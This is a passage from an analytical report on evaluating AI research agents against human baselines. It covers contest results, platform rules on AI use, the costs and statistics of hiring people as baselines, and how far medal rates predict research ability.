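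Contestants' past results still seem to help predict their performance, even with AI help available. In Yao's data, titles explained 5.9% of the differences in performance within a contest before ChatGPT and 4.7% from 2023 to 2025. Recent medals kept most of their predictive value. But the data end in 2025, before Deotte's win, and language models have become much better at this kind of work since then.

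Evaluators have to choose between old leaderboards, whose solutions a model may have learned in training, and new ones, on which an unknown number of people had AI help. If an agent built on GPT-5.4 ties the median team in a 2026 contest, some of the teams around it may have used GPT-5.4 too. As models improve, agents could stay at the 50th percentile for years because their human opponents use the better models too. Their rank would then reflect how much people still add to the model, but not how the model compares with people working without AI.

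## Entering AI systems in live contests

Entering an AI system in a contest that is still running avoids some of the worst problems with saved leaderboards. The organisers score the system on the same test as everyone else, and nobody has yet published a solution that the model could have learned. In a contest that lasts a few hours, the system also has the same time limit as the human contestants.

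Even in a live contest, an AI system and its human competitors can have very different resources. A company may use hundreds of processors and try thousands of programs, while a person has one computer. Time can differ too, since an agent may spend only a day on a Kaggle contest that runs for months. The human field may also be small or full of casual entrants.

### Data-science contests

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoMind*, entered an agent in eight Kaggle contests that were still open. CoMind reads the notebooks and discussions that contestants have already made public, runs four coding agents in parallel, and compares their programs on training data it has held back. It had up to 24 hours and one GPU per contest, and its language model was OpenAI's o4-mini. On average, it ranked above 92.6% of the teams:

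| Contest | CoMind's place | Teams | Medal for that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | gold |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | bronze |
| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | silver |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | silver |

The last column applies Kaggle's usual medal thresholds, whether or not the contest awarded medals. By that standard CoMind reached medal level in all eight contests. On MLE-bench, with the same language model and access to notebooks from before each deadline, it won medals in only 36% of contests.

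Weaker competition probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues report places on live leaderboards and don't say that these were final. Teams that are still working can overtake an agent that stopped after a day, and some of the teams it beat may have only just started. Playground contests are also mainly for practice.

Public notebooks make the ranks harder to interpret. CoMind beat the best public notebook in five of the contests. In the other three, a person who submitted that notebook would have done at least as well. One of the three was Impostor Hunt, where contestants had to spot the fake text in each pair. CoMind placed 26th of 1,037 in that contest, although it had only ten examples on which to compare its programs. It got all ten right within seven hours, and after that it could not tell which programs were better.

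DrivenData, a company that runs data-science contests, has tested agents against its own leaderboards. These weren't live entries, but the company could score the agents on its own tests, so it didn't need to rebuild any. Clark, in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, gave Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex) 24 hours on each of three contests. The table shows where each agent's chosen entry placed, with the place of its best entry in brackets:

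| Contest | Field | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs (practice) | 573 | 51 (20) | 20 (11) |
| Who gets a flu vaccine (practice) | 2,277 | 251 (251) | 297 (297) |
| Recordings of children's literacy exercises (prize) | 37 | 33 (19) | 19 (12) |

The agents did well in the two practice contests and much worse in the one with prizes. There, Claude Code's chosen entry scored below the simple starter solution that DrivenData gives to everyone. The agents often chose their entries badly because they had fitted their programs too closely to the training data. They also rarely started a training run longer than 15 minutes, while leading human entries often train for days. When Clark had Codex continue for nine days, its best entry rose from 12th to 7th.

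The clearest autonomous entry since then has been in Parameter Golf, a contest closer to research that OpenAI ran in 2026. Over eight weeks, more than 1,000 participants worked to improve a model that OpenAI supplied. Weco AI entered an agent called Aiden, which read research papers and other contestants' submissions, ran experiments and published its own improvements. According to a talk at AI Engineer (2026), Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments over 22 days on one server with H100 GPUs and set seven records that OpenAI approved, compared with three for the most successful person.

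The number of records is a rough measure, because one contestant may publish an improvement in several small steps and another may publish it all at once. The human contestants also had help from AI. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes wide use of coding agents, which made it harder to review submissions and decide who deserved credit.

It can also be hard to tell how autonomous an entry was. *Competing with AI Scientists* describes one of the winning solutions in the first phase of a 2025 cosmology contest. Its subtitle calls the approach "fully agent-driven", but the abstract mentions a human in the loop.

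### Programming contests

These are the main results since 2025, including one from a mathematics contest:

| Contest | AI system | Result | Time | Status of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd | 10 hours | exhibition match |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st, ahead of 804 people | 4 hours | special permission |
| Three Codeforces rounds, March 2026 | GrandCode | 1st in each | 2 to 2.5 hours | against the site's rules |
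| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | two days | exhibition match |
| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 1st, 8,300 points to 4,300 | 7 hours | exhibition match |
| Mathematical olympiad, 2026 | NVIDIA | 30 of 42 points | two 4.5-hour sessions | official |
| Informatics olympiad, 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 points to 498.27 | two 5-hour sessions | unofficial |

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs algorithm contests, which require exact solutions to mathematical problems, as on Codeforces. It also runs heuristic contests, which set one large optimisation problem, such as planning a factory's production, and rank programs by how good their answers are.

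ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, won a heuristic contest on when to build and upgrade machines that make other machines. It made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a combined rate of about 20 a minute. The run cost about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees.

AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) allowed human contestants to ask AI for ideas and code, but banned them from generating large numbers of programs automatically because the result would depend mainly on computing power. ALE-Agent therefore used a method forbidden to human contestants, and the people it beat may have had some AI help.

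The win is good evidence that the agent wasn't just recalling a solution. The problem was new, and the agent found a way of rearranging large parts of the production plan that Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, hadn't anticipated. Nochide had expected the problem to be difficult for language models. After reading the agent's logs, he still thought people had done better on one part of the task, but said they couldn't do as much trial and error as the agent.

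OpenAI faced few but extremely strong opponents in the AtCoder finals. AtCoder selects 12 human finalists for each division by their results over the previous year. In the 2025 heuristic final, OpenAI's system led for most of the ten hours before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. A year later, OpenAI's system won both divisions, and it had no internet access in the algorithm final. The Decoder describes it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it that lets it use more computing power, but doesn't say how much it used.

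GrandCode's three wins are harder to assess. In *GrandCode*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different group from CoMind's, report that their system came first in every round. They entered it under three account names, although Codeforces bars AI systems. They note that the site watches high-ranking accounts closely, and they submitted the full set of solutions only when the human contestants had nearly finished. For each round, they report both the score a single account earned and the score the system would have earned without the wait. In the second round, these were 15,008 and 16,511.

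Two of the three rounds were in Division 2, which is meant for lower-rated contestants. Only the second round, on March 28, was for both divisions, so it provides most of the evidence of how the system performs against top competitors. Because the entries were secret, outsiders can't check whether the system also entered other rounds and did worse.

NVIDIA's two olympiad entries show the value of official supervision. At the mathematical olympiad, the official graders gave the system's proofs 30 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the developers' own checking software had estimated about 32, so relying on it would have slightly overstated the result.

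The informatics olympiad scores programs automatically, so marking is less of a problem there. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's system kept to the human limits on time, internet access and submissions. But nobody from the olympiad supervised the run, so readers have to trust the developers' account.

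The system used as many as 760 GPUs at once, far more computing power than any student had. The plan allowed it to write up to 1,800 candidate programs for each problem and choose 50 to submit. NVIDIA had compressed the model so that it could write more programs, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-try score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. Ficek and colleagues say the result shouldn't be read as an equal-resource comparison with people.

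### One win and a stable rating

A first place shows that a system can win, but it is weak evidence of how often the system will win. A contestant with a 5% chance of winning each contest has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of winning at least one of ten.

ALE-Agent had entered several contests before its win. In May 2025 it came 21st among more than 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) puts its earlier finishes between 8th and 53rd. After the win, Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2592 for it, which would rank 66th among AtCoder's active users. This rating is a better guide to the agent's strength at the time than its first-place finish.

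CNews notes that a bad result doesn't lower an AtCoder heuristic rating, so people who have competed for years have had more chances to raise theirs. Ratings also combine short and long contests. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said ALE-Agent did especially well in short ones, where fast programming and tuning matter a lot. In a two-week contest, people have more time to find a better approach.

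Developers can also test whether a win is repeatable by running the system again. After the informatics olympiad, NVIDIA ran its general-purpose version five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the lowest run would have finished behind the top student, who scored 498.27. The system was probably better than the best human contestant on these problems, but it wasn't certain to win. The student made only one attempt, so nobody knows how much that score would vary on a second.

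### When the AI system leads

Once an AI system regularly comes first, its rank can't show further improvement. OpenAI's system came first in the 2026 algorithm final, for example, and a much better system would have received the same rank. Ratings calculated from past rounds are also unreliable for an entrant that always wins.

Margins are more informative until the AI system reaches the maximum score. The five problems in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) are worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, and OpenAI's system scored the full 8,300. The human runner-up solved three problems for 4,300 points. The 4,000-point margin is the value of the two problems that no finalist solved, and a stronger system couldn't have increased it. NVIDIA's system was 65 points short of the maximum at the informatics olympiad, but its 37-point lead over the top student was smaller than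 the 51-point spread between its later runs.

When a system can solve every problem in a contest, evaluators can measure how long it takes. OpenAI's system needed about three hours for one of the two hardest problems in the algorithm final. In tests on earlier contests, it had typically solved the whole problem set in under an hour. A later system that solved the same problem from the final in ten minutes would show clear progress, even with the same final score. But solving time also depends on how many processors the system uses, so developers would need to report both.

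Evaluators could also measure how much longer people would need to catch up with the AI. In *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026), Dębiak said that people would probably need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score in the heuristic final, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. AtCoder could find out by letting finalists continue after the deadline and recording when someone reached the AI's score. It would have to keep the AI's program secret until then and pay some of the world's best programmers for their extra time.

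Harder problems can separate one AI system from another, but they are less useful for comparing AI with people. If none of the 12 finalists can solve a problem, their results show only that it was too hard for them to solve in seven hours. Organisers also can't easily restore the human lead by choosing a different kind of problem. For the 2026 heuristic final, they chose one meant to suit people, and OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. Understanding AI concluded that people probably no longer had a realistic chance of beating the top models in a programming contest.

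### What contest platforms allow

The best-known programming sites now ban most AI use during contests. On Codeforces, the ban also covers people who take part out of competition, so an evaluator can't avoid it by giving up an official ranking. Contestants may use AI to translate problem statements or complete minor bits of code. The site looks for matching programs, but a system that writes a new program each time may not produce a match. The organisers admit they can't strictly enforce every rule online. The site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, also insists on one account per person, a rule that GrandCode's three accounts appear to break.

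AtCoder has had to change its AI rules repeatedly. It extended its ban to the top division of one series of algorithm contests after AI became able to solve many of the easier problems there (*Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*). In heuristic contests, the 2025 ban on automatic mass generation became difficult to apply because a contestant could break it by asking a chat service a normal question. By summer 2026, some ordinary chat services had begun to test and improve programs repeatedly without being told to (AtCoder, *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC*, 2026).

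Since August 29, 2026, AtCoder has allowed little AI use in its short heuristic contests beyond translation and a few code-completion tools. One reason it gives in *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) is that a more expensive AI plan buys a better model and more attempts. It plans to split its long heuristic contests into two divisions, one for people working without AI and one where it expects contestants to use it.

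Data-science sites are more open to AI. Kaggle lets people use it, and the *Code of Conduct & Rules* for ML Marathon, a university contest held on Kaggle, describes coding agents as "allowed and expected". Ishihara's talk on Kaggle's future, *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望* (2026), quotes Kaggle's Meg Risdal as calling for competitions "for models and agents". Sensitive data can be a bigger obstacle. Clark notes that contest rules often forbid sending it to outside companies, which rules out agents built on the leading closed models.

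Bans on AI entries make it hard for independent evaluators to test systems in live contests. Sakana AI had AtCoder's permission, and OpenAI sponsored the finals its systems competed in. A small research group may get neither an invitation nor an exception. It could still copy a round's problems when they appear, let a system work for the length of the round, and submit the saved programs after the round closes. The problems would still be new and the time limit the same, but the system would not get the judge's feedback, which people can use to correct mistakes during the contest.

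But the bans also help anyone who wants a human baseline, because they keep at least some contests in which most people work without AI. AtCoder's planned human-only division would work well for this if the site also let AI systems compete outside the ranking. AtCoder is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit for every contestant. If AtCoder gave an autonomous agent the same limit, a contest could compare people using AI with AI working alone.

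## What it costs to recruit fresh human baselines

Nobody runs contests on most kinds of research work. For those tasks, an evaluator can pay for a fresh human baseline, as OpenAI did for PaperBench.

### What paid participants add

An evaluator who pays participants knows who took part and how long they worked. The evaluator can give people and agents the same files, machines and software, and score both with one grading program on the same rebuilt test set. The evaluator can also watch people work, as METR did when it recorded the screens of the people it hired to do software tasks, partly to prevent cheating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's findings from 50 of the recordings. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to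 submit an answer, so finishing times alone would have made those tasks look harder than they were.

Hiring can't match the scale of a contest. If 1,000 teams each worked ten hours on an MLE-bench contest with the average prize money of $26,000, the organiser paid $2.60 per hour of work. Contractors expect a wage whatever their result. They also have less reason to continue after their paid hours run out, while someone hoping to become a Kaggle Grandmaster may spend three months of evenings working on a contest. The strongest engineers are also hard to hire for a few days. METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster than the people it hired.

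Old contests are also difficult to use because the winners' solutions are now online. An evaluator can block those pages and check the recordings, but can't do much about a participant who read the solutions years ago.

### The bill for MLE-bench

Suppose an evaluator wanted three people to attempt each of MLE-bench's 75 contests for 48 hours. That is 75 × 3 × 48 = 10,800 hours of work, or $1.08 million at an assumed $100 an hour. The total depends heavily on the design:

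| Contests | People per contest | Hours each | Total hours | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 | 48 | 10,800 | $1,080,000 |
| 75 | 3 | 24 | 5,400 | $540,000 |
| 75 | 3 | 100 | 22,500 | $2,250,000 |
| 75 | 1 | 48 | 3,600 | $360,000 |
| 75 | 10 | 48 | 36,000 | $3,600,000 |
| 22 (low complexity) | 3 | 48 | 3,168 | $316,800 |
| 22 (low complexity) | 3 | 8 | 528 | $52,800 |

At $150 an hour, the first design would cost $1.62 million. If each participant kept an A100 processor for two weeks so that experiments could run overnight, computing for the 225 attempts would add roughly $76,000 to $268,000 at the prices Brilliantov and colleagues give. Someone also has to screen applicants, answer questions and check the recordings.

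One pass through the benchmark by an agent takes 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours and costs about $2,700 to $7,300 with model fees, so the labour for the human baseline costs 150 to 400 times as much. But the evaluator pays for the baseline once and can compare many models with it. Other researchers can use the results too. *Think Fast* (2026), for example, used METR's published human completion times for 11 groups of its tasks to study how well models do without writing out their reasoning. A baseline does become outdated, however, as people's tools improve.

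### What METR's baselines cost

METR has probably done more of this work than any other evaluator of AI research ability. Its main collection, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), has 189 tasks in machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues combined 97 of them with RE-Bench's seven research tasks and 66 very short tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

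Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, less than a quarter of the hours in the first MLE-bench design. The people on the longer tasks were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended a university in the world's top 100. On HCAST tasks, METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. It collected about 460 attempts at the 97 tasks and used 286 successful ones. The rest failed or had problems such as people using forbidden AI tools.

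In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein of METR estimated from memory that the HCAST baselines cost tens of thousands of dollars, or possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost more than timing people on them, and a new baseline for MLE-bench would avoid the cost of creating tasks.

### How pay and recruitment changed the results

METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but its bonuses gave anyone stuck on a hard task a reason to guess or give up and move to an easier one. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the people in the same way as for the models and got only about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low, and they are probably right, since many people seem to have stopped for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The same people could have set a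 much higher "human level" under a different pay scheme.

METR sets a task's length by averaging only the successful attempts. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises this, because people could drop tasks and mostly had to stop after eight hours. Suppose one person finishes a task in three hours and two others stop, unfinished, after eight. METR's method gives a length of three hours. Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, also counts the unfinished attempts. If the chance of finishing is the same in every hour, the estimated average time is

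(3 + 8 + 8) / 1 = 19 hours

This estimate divides the total time worked by the number of people who finished. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because someone quitting out of boredom is weak evidence of how long the task takes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts in METR's data raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

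Even the choice of average affects the estimated length of a task. METR uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the ordinary mean does. For times of two, four and 16 hours, the geometric mean is about five hours and the ordinary mean is 7.3. Across METR's tasks, the ordinary mean would give lengths about 25% higher.

The choice of people had a larger effect. Kwa and colleagues timed outside contractors and METR's own maintainers on real issues from METR's software. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A "two-hour task" in METR's results is therefore closer to a task that takes a new employee two hours than to one that takes someone who knows the project two hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons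 of Frontier AI Models* recommends reading it that way.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's human sample "exceedingly small" and biased. This matters less for measuring a trend than for judging whether one agent has reached human level. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of models' horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. An error in one person's time affects old and new models alike, so it mostly cancels out of a trend. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would remain when comparing a single agent with humans, which is the comparison a fresh baseline for MLE-bench would have to support.

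Direct comparisons between models and people can be extremely sensitive to how well the people perform. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a horizon defined as the task length at which a model's success rate matches that of METR's participants. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date for reaching human level would move much less, from early 2026 to late 2026.

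### Tasks that take days or weeks

Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged task collection that METR (2026) released in January, has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR acknowledges in its notes that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

By early 2026, models were succeeding at so many of the tasks that METR, in its *Progress Report* (2026), described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated and said it needed much longer tasks. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

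Rein expected baselines for tasks that take weeks or months to get "pretty expensive". A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so three attempts at a month-long task would cost $50,100 at $100 an hour. If half the attempts failed, getting three successes would take about six attempts and cost $100,200. Baselines for 31 such tasks would cost $3.1 million.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. METR estimates that AI models' time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, if an evaluator took 131 days to hire people, run month-long attempts and check the results, time horizons would have doubled by the end.

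### The statistics of three people

Three attempts reveal very little about a single task. Suppose three people take part in an old Kaggle contest and beat 40%, 60% and 80% of the teams. Their average percentile is 60 and their standard deviation is 20. The 95% interval for the average of all such people is

60 ± 4.30 × 20 / √3 ≈ 60 ± 50

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three results also give a poor estimate of how much people vary. The interval covers almost the whole leaderboard. With ten people and the same spread, it would shrink to about ±14.

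Results that record only success or failure are no better. If all three people fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 63%, since at that rate three people would all fail about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

Averages over many tasks are far more precise, but only if the evaluator hires enough different people. With P people making N attempts in total, the standard error of the average is

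SE = √(σₚ² / P + σₑ² / N)

Here σₚ is the variation in people's general skill and σₑ is the remaining variation from one attempt to the next. Suppose these are 15 and 20 percentile points. If 225 people each attempt one MLE-bench contest, the standard error is 1.7 points. If 15 people attempt 15 contests each, it rises to 4.1, although the evaluator pays for the same 10,800 hours. Each of those 15 people would also have to work full-time for 18 weeks. Most evaluators will find a small group easier to manage, but the results will depend more on who is in it.

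If the baseline is the best of several attempts, "human level" rises whenever the evaluator has money to hire more people. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. An agent exactly as good as the participants would lose to the best of three in three comparisons out of four.

The best of three human attempts can still be useful, for example to estimate what a laboratory could get by giving a problem to three engineers and keeping the best solution. The agent should then get three attempts too, and its best should be chosen the same way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to justify their choice of human statistic unless it is the mean or the same measure they report for the model. PaperBench compares the best human attempts with o1's average, so it would need such a justification.

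### A checklist for human baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that many claims of "super-human" performance rest on weak comparisons. They drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report baselines. They then reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist of these recommendations and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

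A Kaggle leaderboard would do badly on design, because nobody designed it as a baseline. The evaluator can't choose the people or their hours afterwards. It does better on execution, since all the teams faced the same test and metric, and many had a strong reason to do well. For reporting, the items in *STREAM (ChemBio)* allow a more detailed assessment:

| Item | What a Kaggle leaderboard provides |
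|---|---|
| Number of participants | an exact count of teams |
| Qualifications | little beyond Kaggle titles, which people may have earned later |
| Recruitment | contestants chose to enter |
| Human results | every ranked team's score |
| Test conditions | rules and dates, but not hours or hardware |
| Differences from the AI's test | nothing, so the benchmark's developers have to supply them |

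Fresh baselines tend to have few participants but good records of how they worked, whereas leaderboards have many scores from people whose effort is unknown. PaperBench could describe its participants' backgrounds, hours and hardware, but had only three human results at 48 hours. Neither kind of baseline can replace the other, so an evaluator would ideally have some of each.

### Cheaper ways to combine old and new results

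An evaluator can fix particular faults in a historical baseline for much less than $1 million. The costs below are for labour and assume $100 an hour, except for the medallists, who would probably expect more:

| Design | Error it removes | Main error that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late submissions to Kaggle | mismatch between old and rebuilt tests | unknown human effort and older tools | almost none |
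| Expert time estimates, 3 hours per contest | none directly, but they give a rough scale of effort | mistakes by the estimators | $22,500 |
| 30 people, one contest each, 48 hours | unknown effort, older tools and mismatched tests | a small sample of people and contests | $144,000 |
| 30 past medallists, 24 hours each, at $200 an hour | unequal time, hardware and score feedback | memory of the contest | $144,000 |

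Late submissions are the obvious first step where Kaggle still accepts them.

Estimating how long a task would take people is cheap and increasingly common. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks "estimated to require" two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it reached 35%. If the two-to-four-hour tasks actually take people twice as long, the 46% belongs in the four-to-eight-hour category and the agents are better than they appear.

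Estimates can also be wrong by different amounts for easy and hard tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that experts' time estimates for fixing bugs in open-source software fell furthest below contractors' actual times on the easiest fixes. An evaluator should therefore time people on a few tasks of each length to correct the other estimates.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* used a language model to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI assistance. Researchers who work without AI are now hard to find, so an estimate may be the only practical way to include them. Their scarcity also makes the estimate hard to check.

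METR has tried to estimate the effort behind the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The speedrun's public record lists 82 improvements but not the work that went into them. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a language model estimate the effort separately. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain. The interviews also revealed that most of the time went into failed ideas, which the record leaves out. Similar interviews with Kaggle medallists could replace some of the guesses about how long they worked, although people may not remember a contest from 2016 well.

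Hiring people for a sample of contests would correct more errors than any of these methods. Suppose 30 engineers, each given modern tools and 48 hours, beat an average of 65% of the teams on the old leaderboards when scored on the same rebuilt tests as the agent. An agent at the 55th percentile would then be ahead of the median historical team but behind the average engineer hired. The evaluator could use the 65th percentile as a provisional reference point for contests outside the sample.

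Testing one person in each of 30 contests gives a more precise human baseline than testing three people in each of ten, for the same 1,440 hours. If the standard deviation is 25 points between individuals within a contest and 15 points between contest averages, the standard error is √(15²/30 + 25²/30) ≈ 5.3 points with 30 contests and √(15²/10 + 25²/30) ≈ 6.6 with ten. Even with 30 contests, the margin of about ten points either way would be too wide to separate agents with similar scores.

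Past medallists would provide the best check on the time limit. Each could repeat a contest they had entered, this time under the agent's limits, and the evaluator could compare the result with their original rank. This would largely remove the effect of differences in skill between people. But a medallist who remembers the winning method would have the same kind of advantage that METR's maintainers had over its contractors. The evaluator could reduce that advantage by giving medallists a similar contest they never entered, but could then no longer compare the result with their own earlier one.

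## What a human-level score says about research ability

A faultless human baseline would still only show how an agent compares with people on the benchmark's own tasks. The thresholds in the companies' safety policies are about replacing research staff or speeding up AI development. To get from a medal rate to either of those, an evaluator has to accept a chain of claims:

1. The agent does as well as human contestants on the benchmark.
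2. It can do machine-learning engineering outside the benchmark.
3. It can do AI research.
4. Its work speeds up AI progress.

Each claim could be true while the next one is false.

### A prediction from 2024

Chan and colleagues argued in MLE-bench's ethics statement that a model able to solve "a large fraction of MLE-bench" could probably also carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. The contests require much of what researchers do every day, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and working out why a model performs badly. At least two engineers from leading AI companies screened each contest, and some contests are open research problems. An agent works alone for up to 24 hours, so a medal is some evidence that it can correct its own mistakes.

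The same paper raises the main objection, that researchers often have to find the problem, the data and the metric themselves. Chan and colleagues encouraged other evaluators to build tests closer to the work of people who train large language models.

No agent had come close to that level at the time, so nobody could check the prediction. By August 2026, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 73.3% and PRAXIST 80.0%, both large fractions by any standard.

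### Medical imaging

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested agents in a more specialised field, with a benchmark of 20 medical-imaging challenges. In each challenge, an agent has to prepare the data, train a model and produce a submission within realistic limits on time and computing power. The agents used the AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent scaffolds with GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models, and most of their submissions ranked at the 0th percentile against human experts.

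In Kulibaba and colleagues' test on 15 of MLE-bench's easier contests, the same three scaffolds had beaten between 32.5% and 41.2% of human entrants. Some of the language models were different, but GPT-5 is newer than any in that test, so weaker models are unlikely to explain the drop.

Kenia and colleagues attribute the result to gaps in the agents' domain knowledge and engineering. The human field was probably stronger too, since few people enter a medical-imaging challenge casually. A Kaggle medallist who had never worked with a medical scan might also do badly at first. And a bottom rank doesn't show how far behind an agent was, because a program slightly worse than the last human entry ranks no higher than a useless one.

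GPT-5 came out in 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. ReX-MLE is therefore good evidence that the contest skills of 2025's agents didn't transfer to a demanding specialty, but much weaker evidence about agents in late 2026. Running Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on the same 20 challenges would test a more current agent.

### Whether medal rates and research scores rise together

Results for 2024 models on MLE-bench and PaperBench don't agree well. Using the AIDE scaffold, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of its MLE-bench attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6%. On PaperBench, which tests whether models can replicate research papers, o1 trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about eight points in one scaffold and led it by about eight in another. This comparison is weak evidence because o1-preview and o1 are different versions, and two models are far too few to establish a correlation.

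An evaluator could run 20 systems on both benchmarks and correlate the scores. A strong correlation would be less impressive than it looked, because newer models do better on almost everything. If x is the medal rate, y the research score and t the model's release date, the correlation that remains after allowing for the date is

r(xy, given t) = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

Suppose medal rates and research scores correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with release date. After controlling for release date, the correlation between them is (0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225) ≈ 0.28. Medal rates would then be a poor guide to which of two models released in the same month is the better researcher, even though both scores had risen together for years.

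### Research tasks at OpenAI

Agents' abilities are uneven across research tasks. In its own research work, OpenAI put agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Three months after an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists in a programming contest, the company's agents failed three quarters of the tasks in one kind of practical programming. The contest system may have used far more computing power than an agent gets for an ordinary task, so this doesn't compare the same system on two kinds of work. But it suggests that a contest win is weak evidence of how well an agent will write code inside a large company's existing software.

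A contest also makes it unusually easy to tell good work from bad, because an agent can score its programs on training data it has held back. Much research has no such score. The lack of a score can't be the only difficulty, because engineers can usually test serving code too. Familiarity with the code may matter more there, as it did when METR compared outside contractors with its own maintainers.

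### Two rejected papers

A team led from Princeton University has tested agents on research without a ready-made metric. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the method, which the team calls a shadow evaluation. The team took two unpublished AI papers and asked their authors to write down the main research questions. Agents then had six days to investigate those questions and write their own papers, which the original authors reviewed. Because the human papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online.

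The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind Claude Code's high medal rate. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They criticised weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and writing that was very hard to follow.

The agents did well at the parts of the job that most resemble a Kaggle contest. They set up GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They read the literature and proposed research directions that the reviewers found impressive. But they soon dropped those directions based on poor or synthetic data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. They spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets. Their automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded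 by adding caveats to the text.

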